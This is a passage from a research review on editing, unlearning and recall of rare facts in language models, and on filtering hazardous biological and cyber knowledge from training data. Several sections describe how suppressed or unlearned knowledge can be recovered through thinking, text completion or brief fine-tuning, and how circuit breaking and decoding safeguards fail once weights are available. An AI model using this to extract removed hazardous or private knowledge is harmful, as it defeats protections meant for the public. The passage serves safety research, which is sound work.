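*Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* tested edits that insert true answers rather than false ones. The researchers took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted how many of 37 million PubMed abstracts mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. Software matched synonyms such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". They called a fact rare if fewer than 10 abstracts mentioned both. Of the 28,375 test facts, 22,952 were rare, and only 210 had at least 1,000 such abstracts.

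The study used two biomedical models (BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM) and four general ones (Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5). It compared the editing methods ROME, MEMIT, in-context editing, fine-tuning one layer, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a targeted edit.

Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy on rare facts was 22.9% lower, in relative terms, than its accuracy on facts with at least 1,000 abstracts. The gap for Llama 2 was 16.9%. Editing with ROME raised BioMedLM's accuracy on rare facts by about 52%, but its accuracy on them was still 16.2% lower than on common facts.

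The usual editing tests showed smaller differences. The table gives the results for the rarest and most common groups.

| Method | Original prompt, rare | Original prompt, common | Reworded, rare | Reworded, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 98.7% | 68.4% | 72.5% |
| MEMIT | 86.2% | 89.9% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| MEND | 91.3% | 91.0% | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| In-context editing | 83.9% | 85.9% | 43.7% | 48.8% |
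| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 44.6% |

ROME inserted rare and common facts almost equally well. The difference was larger when the question was reworded, but it was still only 3 to 5 percentage points for any method. Edits to rare and common facts also preserved unrelated answers about equally well.

Much of the remaining gap comes from questions with several correct answers. For example, hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Such questions make up 90.4% of the rare group and a smaller share of the common groups. For questions with one correct answer, accuracy before editing hardly changed with the number of abstracts. Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy was 42.2% higher on rare facts with one answer than on rare facts with several. After ROME edits, it was still 16.4% higher.

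Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The study marks a reply as correct only if it matches the answer in the chosen fact, even when the subject has several correct answers, so "stroke" gets no credit if the expected answer is "heart disease". Subjects with many answers also tend to have fewer abstracts for each one. The strict marking therefore affects low-frequency facts more, and the overall gap overstates the effect of rarity alone.

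### True answers and false answers

The biomedical results are compatible with the finding that edits to popular facts are less robust. When an edit supplies a true answer, what the model learned about the fact in pretraining supports the edit. Thousands of abstracts connect diabetes with insulin, so a model edited to give that answer can also rely on its pretraining when the question changes. For a rare disease, the model has little to rely on except the edit.

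The same earlier knowledge makes it harder to edit in a false answer. A model that has seen Paris described as the capital of France many thousands of times will tend to return to Paris when the question is reworded. Obscure facts are easier to edit, especially if the model didn't know the original answer.

The two findings also use different measures: accuracy after editing, which includes what the model already knew, and how far an edit carries over to new wording. Inserting both a true and a false answer for the same facts, at several levels of frequency, would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of whether the inserted answer is true. Real updates to outdated facts resemble the false edits because they contradict the training data.

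### Damage to other facts

Updating one fact can also make a model wrong about others. Zhang and colleagues built their fact graph, FactProp, to measure this damage. It contains 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, all checked against Wikidata. It excludes relations that often have several correct answers, such as a person's children, and so avoids the main scoring problem in the biomedical study.

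They tested four models: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. For each update, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 150 questions that taught a false answer, along with 500 unrelated questions meant to limit side effects. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away from the updated fact. The flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

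flip rate = facts that became wrong / facts that were correct before the update

Across the four models, 36% of about 139,000 previously correct answers flipped. The rates were 38%, 52%, 34% and 21%, in the order above. Name similarity explained little of this, since its correlation with flipping was only 0.05.

Facts with popular answers flipped more often in all four models, even when the updated fact was rare. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that updates to popular facts damage more of the surrounding knowledge, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. But in their runs on that model without any protection, updates to 10 rare facts produced a higher average flip rate (85.1%) than updates to 10 popular ones (80.5%). The claim that popular facts are more vulnerable therefore has better support than the claim that updating them spreads more damage.

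The popularity score depends only on the answer, so the country of a tiny Canadian village counts as popular even if few pages mention the village. FactProp therefore shows that facts with widely shared answers are vulnerable, but not that facts that appear often in the training data are.

Popular answers may also be concentrated in certain relations, such as the country of a city. A model trained to give one false answer to 150 questions might start giving it to other questions of the same type. That would affect facts about countries more than facts about unusual objects, whatever their frequency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the relation from the effect of popularity.

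### Protecting popular facts during an update

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PopAnchor, discourages the model from changing its answers to a small set of prompts, called anchors, that have popular answers. Training minimizes

L = L(update) + 0.1 × Σ KL(original model ‖ updated model)

The sum runs over the anchor prompts, and KL measures how far the updated model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The main tests used 100 anchors, though even five reduced the damage. The table compares average flip rates with different kinds of anchors. In the tests on CounterFact and another benchmark, MQuAKE, each model learned 100 updates at once, and the test facts shared no entities with the updates or anchors.

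| Test and model | No anchors | Popular | Random | Rare | Similar to updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactProp, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 55.7% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 77.7% |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| MQuAKE, Gemma-4-31B | 9.3% | 6.2% | 35.1% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

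Popular anchors gave the lowest average in all five rows, but in three of them most of the tested facts still flipped. On MQuAKE, Gemma did almost four times worse with random anchors than with none, which is odd for a method that only restrains change. Results may vary a lot between training runs.

Without anchors, the damage looks more like a general effect of fine-tuning than errors spreading along connections between facts. Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90% of its correct answers about entities that had no part in the updates, and its flip rate on FactProp fell only from 80% at two links to 75% at five. A gentler update might produce a different pattern, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one set of training settings in their main experiments.

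### Facts the model has just learned

The FactProp results concern facts that models already knew, while Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied newly learned facts in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answered essentially all of them correctly, then trained it on something else and retested it on the original facts. The facts came from three sources: pairs of random eight-character strings, questions about obscure entities from the PopQA benchmark, and general trivia from TriviaQA.

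| Facts taught first | Accuracy after learning other facts | Accuracy after chat, code or maths training | Accuracy after learning other facts, with REMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 13.5% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| Obscure entities (PopQA) | 47.0% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 39.8% | 57.9% | 88.9% |

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose REMIX, which mixes random word sequences into the first round of training and ordinary text into the second. They suggest this helps the model store facts in earlier and more varied layers, where later training interferes with them less.

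Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail data is the hardest to retain, and Zhang and colleagues cite their work for this. The results for random strings support that conclusion, but the results for real facts don't. Llama retained slightly more facts about obscure entities than trivia, and Mistral-7B retained about 83% of each after learning other facts, compared with 15% of the strings. All the facts were unfamiliar to the models at the start, so the trivia wasn't a sample of well-known facts. The experiment is better evidence about arbitrary strings, such as account numbers, than about rare facts in general.

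When Chen and colleagues mixed 200 of the 2,000 strings into the later chat, code and maths training, accuracy on the whole set rose from 40% to 84%. Reviewing those 200 could not have taught the model the other 1,800, so it had probably still encoded many strings that it could no longer recall.

A model can quickly lose newly taught facts even if updates do more damage to popular facts it has long known than to rare ones. FactProp excludes rare facts that the model never learned or couldn't already recall. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 common facts and 20 of 100 rare ones, and an update makes it lose 40% of the common facts it knows and 30% of the rare ones. It loses a larger share of the common facts, but it still knows 54 of them and only 14 of the rare ones. During pretraining, Gottesman and colleagues' model also learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones, perhaps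 because it knew more of them and so had more to forget.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the causes may also differ. A model may lose rare facts because keeping them does little to reduce its training loss, and it may lose popular facts because they conflict directly with the update. Neither study tested this by teaching a model new facts at several frequencies and tracking them alongside facts from pretraining. DUET did something similar for unlearning by comparing pretrained and fine-tuned versions of one model, and found that the source of the knowledge changed which facts lost more accuracy.

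The distinction also matters for edits that are meant to last. A replacement answer is a newly taught fact, even when the fact it replaces is old and popular. If a developer overwrites Velin's leaked address with a false one and later fine-tunes the model on other facts, the model could lose the false address and again output the real one, which it learned from 4,000 copies.

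## Recall tests: rare facts that a model holds but does not state

Newer experiments suggest that large models hold many rare facts that they fail to state when asked directly. Older studies usually took a wrong answer about a rare fact to mean that the model had never learned it. The newer findings affect how to read most of the unlearning and editing results above, because those results come from asking models questions.

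### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal and colleagues showed that language models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The rare questions were not harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents.

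Larger models did better, but gains on rare facts were slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) also found that models struggle with rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) write in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that researchers have typically blamed such results on limited capacity. But Kandpal and colleagues compared one short answer per question with a list of accepted answers, so a model that held a fact but failed to produce it would score the same as a model that had never seen it.

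### Encoded facts that a model cannot recall

To separate these cases, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and tested whether models could complete the original text. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names three founding members, and the test text stops just before the bassist's name. A second version adds a question to the end of the same text. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of a model's eight answers to either version are right, excluding answers that can't be graded.

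A fact counts as known if the model also passes four questions without the text, again by getting more than half of its answers right on each. Two ask for the bassist and two ask, in reverse, for the band. Models answered these questions both with and without thinking (writing out reasoning before the answer). The encoding test never allowed thinking, so that models couldn't work out a fact they didn't hold.

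The table shows results for Gemini-3-Pro, one of 13 models in the study. It compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Measure | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Smaller models often lacked the facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

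The scoring rules exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each kind of test for 90% of popular facts and 80% of rare ones, and its successes on different tests are independent. It would then encode 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but know only 66% and 41%. The rules alone would turn the same 10-point difference in test performance into a 3-point gap in encoding and a 25-point gap in recall.

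Successes on the same fact are far from independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. Reverse questions also provide evidence of failed recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions alone, but only 74% on reverse questions. When models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models recognized many answers that they couldn't produce.

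The source text might also help a model guess. The smallest Gemma did poorly, which suggests that the text rarely reveals the answer, though a larger model would guess better. Testing models on facts from after their training ended would show how much guessing helps.

### How thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, so it is not obvious why thinking should help.

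Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps models recall facts. One is that it gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original, accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

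The other reason thinking helps is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. When the researchers turned thinking off and gave the model the list without the tenth king, it still answered correctly. Meaningless text of similar length did not help.

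This process can also mislead a model. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

Prompting a model to reason may not have the same effect as training it to reason. When Gemma 3, which had no such training, was prompted to reason, it was more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but was less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to reason do not do their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

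### A study in which thinking recovered little

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture, and posed them to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered each question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

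Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the most-viewed tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown for every model. Thinking raised Gemma-4-12B's share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English, but more than 75% remained unknown in both languages.

gpt-oss-120B recalled more Arabic facts when it reasoned longer, but with diminishing returns. At low effort it generated an average of 73 reasoning tokens and recalled 11.5% of the facts. At medium effort it generated 359 tokens and recalled 14.6%, and at high effort it generated 1,420 and recalled 16.1%. The 16.1% figure may be too high, because many high-effort answers reached the length limit and the study excluded facts with too few usable answers.

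Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing from the models, but failed recall could also explain their evidence. For 91% to 98% of these facts, the models gave no correct answer in eight attempts, which is also what one would expect from a model that holds a fact and can't recall it. They also show that a simple classifier can predict from a model's internal activations whether it will know an answer, but those activations could reflect failed recall as easily as missing knowledge.

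The facts that the models didn't know also tended to overlap. When one model didn't know a fact, a model from another family also didn't know it in 76% to 99% of cases, 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall rate of not knowing facts. This is consistent with a shared gap in the training data, but facts that are rare everywhere could also be hard for every model to recall.

### Why the two studies disagree

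The studies differ in the facts, the models and, above all, what they measured.

| Feature | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150 from the openings of Wikipedia articles | 791,060 from Arabic Wikipedia |
| Models | 13, from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 | Five open models, 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Test for encoding | Completing the source text | None |
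| Standard for knowing | More than half right on each of four questions | At least 75% right on one question |
| Thinking gain, as a share of | Encoded facts not recalled directly | All facts |

The last row alone can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose Gemma-4-12B had encoded only 12% of the Arabic facts, a figure invented for illustration. It recalled 6.5% without thinking, so another 5.5% would be encoded but not recalled. Thinking added 2.5 percentage points, or about 45% of those unrecalled facts, which is within the range that Calderon and colleagues report. Thinking could therefore work equally well in both studies and still make little difference to a model that has encoded few of the facts.

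Gemma-4-12B plausibly lacks most of them, because smaller models encoded far fewer of the Wikipedia facts and had much larger encoding gaps between popular and rare ones. The choice of facts probably matters too. Developers tend to train on text like the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and other sites copy such text, even when the article gets few visits. Details of Arab culture may appear less often and in fewer languages.

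Marking errors account for some, but not most, of the unknown facts. Aijaz and colleagues marked responses by searching for accepted answers as text strings, which wrongly rejected about 4.5% of Gemma-4-12B's answers. Running the completion test on the Arabic facts would show directly how many the models had encoded.

### Three models with the same score

Direct questions may therefore underestimate what a model holds, especially rare facts. A low score can mean that the model lacks the facts, fails to recall them, or has a safeguard that keeps it from stating them. In the invented example below, three models each answer 10 of 100 questions about obscure facts correctly. Model A never trained on the pages that state the facts. Model B trained on those pages but can't recall most of the facts. Model C could recall most of the facts until its developer applied unlearning.

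| Test | A: absent | B: recall fails | C: suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions before unlearning | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Direct questions now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direct questions with thinking | 12 | 50 | 25 |
| Completing the source text | 12 | 85 | 60 |
| Direct questions after brief training on other facts from the pages | 10 | 35 | 65 |

Model A can only guess, as a model must with the unseen facts behind the seen-once bound. Model B could reveal much more to a user who turns on thinking or who already has part of the source text, as some of the attackers in *Hubble* do. Model C's earlier score shows that unlearning changed its answers, but the lower rows show that much of the knowledge remains.

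If the developer also applied unlearning to Model B, an unchanged score of 10 would not show whether the method had worked. This problem affects rare facts more often, because they are the ones models most often encode without recalling, as Claude's results on niche people in ShadowBench also suggest.

The other tests can also mislead. Unlearning may have trained Model C against the same text that the completion test uses, so a low score would not prove that the facts were gone. If brief further training on a few of the facts restores the others, as it did with Chen and colleagues' random strings, this can provide separate evidence that the model still held them.

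Refusals are no more reliable as evidence. Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" or something similar for 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic but only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English. A tester who tested in only one language could easily misjudge how the model would respond in the other.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Fine-tuning can help a model state what it already holds, but teaching it new facts can have the opposite effect. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took its most probable answer and 16 random samples.

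They then sorted the facts by how often the answers were right. The "never right" group made up 36% of the facts, and all 170 answers for each of these facts were wrong. The "rarely right" group had correct answers only among the random samples. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions after 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts from a single group.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions | Test facts the model had always got right | Test facts it had sometimes got right |
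|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Sometimes right | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| Rarely right | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Never right | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning the model on facts it had never recalled correctly made it fail on many that it had always recalled correctly. Training on facts it had sometimes recalled correctly helped most, probably because this taught it to produce answers it held only weakly.

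The damage came mainly late in training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In runs that mixed the two, the researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

If half the training facts are unknown, accuracy reaches about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. It falls to 36.4% once the model has learned all the facts. Stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts avoids most of the loss.

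The model may still hold some of the facts it was "never right" about, for the same reason as in the Arabic study. *Thinking to Recall* cites evidence that models can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. The slow learning suggests that the model lacked many of these facts, but the experiment had no completion test to confirm this.

Later papers look for causes and remedies. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) tests different types of knowledge separately, since earlier experiments mixed them in training. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which could explain some of the damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses self-distillation, which here means keeping the model's predictions close to those of a copy saved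 after the first pass through the data.

These results complicate unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model rare facts, because the teaching may weaken the model's recall of other facts. Researchers should therefore measure damage from unlearning against the model as it was after the teaching. Similarly, testers who use fine-tuning for elicitation may reduce the model's ability to state facts it already holds if they train it on new ones.

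### A copyright safeguard that may suppress rare facts

Some safeguards leave a model's weights alone and change its output as it generates text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, designed one to stop models from reciting copyrighted books. (This is a different team from the one that counted entities in Dolma.) It combines a "risky" model, trained on all kinds of text, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the next-token probabilities are

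p ∝ p(safe)^(1−w) × p(risky)^w

The weight w is the value closest to 1 that keeps the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and prompts that look like memorized text start with a smaller budget.

A rare fact can use up this budget because the safe model is unlikely to have learned it. Suppose the risky model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the budget for that token is 1. If the fact is common and the safe model gives the name a probability of 0.3, the combined model can keep the full 0.9 and use about 0.8 of the budget. If the fact is rare and the safe model gives the name 0.001, keeping 0.9 would use about 5.9, so the combined model's probability falls to about 0.22. These figures treat all other words as a single alternative. Budget left over from easier words could cover an occasional rare name, but reciting a long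 passage would require large amounts repeatedly.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. They had the combined model write biographies and sorted the subjects by how often each appears in text. As the budget grew, accuracy on frequent subjects recovered quickly, while accuracy on rare subjects rose more slowly and levelled off much lower.

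Llama was already unreliable on rare subjects without the safeguard, which explains part of this difference. The lower final level mostly reflects that unreliability, so the slower recovery is better evidence that the safeguard harms recall of rare facts. He et al. say only that the method "may" suppress them.

Overall factual accuracy was almost the same with a 7-billion-parameter safe model as with the smaller one at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, although the researchers expect a more capable safe model to reduce the loss of accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was 52% with the larger safe model and 53% with the smaller one, but the larger one improved fluency. The paper doesn't report whether rare subjects benefited more than others.

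This effect could be useful for private data. If the risky model alone had been trained on Marta Velin's leaked address, the safeguard would make the address less likely to appear, just as it does with a harmless rare fact. But Llama's weights would still hold the address, and anyone who could run Llama without the safe model could try to extract it.

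## Evidence on hazardous knowledge: is it rare, and which safeguards remove it

Safeguards outside a model's weights stop working once anyone can download the weights and run them without those safeguards. Developers of open-weight models therefore want the weights to lack knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The experiments on ordinary facts gave different results for rare and common knowledge, so it matters whether hazardous knowledge is rare or common in training data.

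### What WMDP tests

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

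A public test can't contain dangerous information, so the questions cover material close to it. Each may concern research that a dangerous project would build on, a less sensitive topic in the same field, or one component of a larger capability. Topics include the history of biological weapons, laboratory methods in virology, and well-known security tools. The team then removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

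A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps, as Li and colleagues point out.

Models can also guess many of the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, where chance is 25%. Three language models that saw only the options all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. The team left those 405 out of its main multiple-choice test.

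### How common the material is

A dangerous project would draw on isolated facts, widely published science and the skill of combining them, and frequency in training data probably matters differently for each. An isolated fact, such as an odd result from a single paper, may be as rare as a private phone number. Widely published science appears in textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias. Li and colleagues say that parts of their biosecurity material are mainly knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. Occurrences of the skill of combining facts can't be counted as they can for a fact, because a model presumably develops the skill from reasoning on every subject.

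No published study appears to sort hazardous facts by how often they occur in training data. The closest evidence is the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of a corpus of about 410 million web documents. A keyword filter removed 8.42% of them, or about 34.5 million. A stricter filter, which also required a classifier to rate the document as probably hazardous, removed 0.94%, or about 3.9 million.

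Both figures include false positives. A more sensitive setting of the same classifier flagged a news report on oil prices and an article about a basketball tournament, both mentioning COVID-19. More importantly, the number of documents on a subject doesn't show how often each fact appears. Four million documents could repeat the same ten thousand facts hundreds of times each, or state millions of facts once or twice.

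Many specialist details are probably rare, but much of the science behind them is common, and WMDP scores mix the two.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The annealing stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific and instructional text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data.

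The keyword filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The team either removed every flagged document or used the classifier, a small language model, to find and keep the harmless ones. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

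The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology and on general tests. In the completion test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both hazardous biology tests.

| Filter in pretraining / annealing | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
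| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier / both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the completion scores down to about chance and hardly affected general knowledge, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 10 points above chance. The model may have learned the remaining knowledge from documents the filter missed or from ordinary biology, and some questions may still be guessable.

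The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of hazardous biology. It scored only 11 points above chance on the completion test. On the full set of biology questions, it scored 53%, compared with 83% for Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 open-weight model. A stronger model might learn more from the documents a filter misses.

The filtered models were much harder to retrain than models with safeguards added after training. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, which amounted to two passes through the papers and about 300 million tokens in total. The papers include sources for the test questions, so seeing the source text twice during fine-tuning did not undo the filtering. This fits the earlier evidence that a few exposures to a text rarely give a model usable knowledge of its facts.

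Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, failed quickly even under further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same training didn't improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not a lot for a determined attacker, although good training material may be expensive to collect.

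Filtering training data doesn't help when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that came with the abstract of a relevant paper, because they could still read and apply facts they hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the answer. The team notes that a person who can search for such passages may get little extra help from the model.

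The researchers also tried replacing hazardous knowledge with false information by training filtered models on altered versions of the papers. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, and the researchers suspect the altered papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch. Its WMDP accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Since chance is 25%, filtering removed a third of the above-chance performance. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

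The same study shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues built six types of classifier, and a large model prompted with a description of harmful content did best on machine-written test documents. But when they used it to check the documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting filter slightly increased WMDP accuracy instead of reducing it. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the test documents.

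The accuracy of the *Deep Ignorance* filter is similarly uncertain. Its keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but that set was mostly scientific papers, and the team did not measure accuracy on the real corpus. A forum post that describes the same science in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms.

Commercial developers reveal little about how they filter training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, describes the large AI companies as "incredibly secretive" about such work.

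### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

A filter that misses a fixed share of documents leaves many copies of a common fact and few or none of a rare one. The table shows the average number of documents that remain, and the probability that none remain, if the filter catches each document independently with a probability of 95% or 98%.

| Documents that state the fact | Left at 95% | Chance none is left | Left at 98% | Chance none is left |
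|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | Almost 0 | 20 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 2 | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.02 | 98% |

A model can sometimes learn a fact from 50 documents. If BLOOM's accuracy in Kandpal and colleagues' trivia tests rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, it would be about 45% at 1,000 documents and 32% at 50. Removing 95% of 1,000 relevant documents would then reduce the model's accuracy by less than a third.

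If a fact appeared in 20 documents, the filter would leave one on average. The model would probably learn very little from it, judging by how little single copies affected the *Hubble* models. Imperfect filtering should therefore work much better on isolated facts than on widely published science.

Real filters, however, don't miss documents independently. A filter trained on scientific English may miss every discussion of a fact in another language or in slang. In the extreme case, a filter that catches 95% of hazardous documents would remove all 20 documents for 95% of such facts and none for the other 5%. Those 5% would be completely unprotected, even though an average of one document per fact would still remain.

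Hazardous passages can also appear inside harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from short phrases in English documents. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the relevant tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered medical text from the training data, either by removing documents or by hiding individual tokens. At the largest size, the model trained with documents removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained with tokens hidden did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Medicine is a common subject, so filtering can evidently suppress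 frequent knowledge if it catches nearly every passage.

Imperfect labels weakened the effect, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by setting a poor classifier to flag more text. This also filters out more harmless text, and it works only if the classifier gives the passages it previously missed at least a moderately high score, which is least likely for passages unlike anything it trained on.

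Researchers disagree about whether filtering gets easier or harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering put larger models at a greater disadvantage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because in the poisoning experiments a nearly constant number of documents could influence models of any size.

Both could be right, because Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more than a smaller filtered model. The risk of misuse depends on how much the filtered model knows, not on how far it trails its unfiltered counterpart.

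### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking (SGTM) for cases where a filter will inevitably miss some documents. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject updates only the reserved part. Some text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and text with no confident label updates the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

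The method relies on what the researchers call absorption. Once labelled examples have taught the model to use the reserved part for a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to change mainly the reserved part. To measure how well this works, they define

leakage = tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled tokens on the unwanted subject

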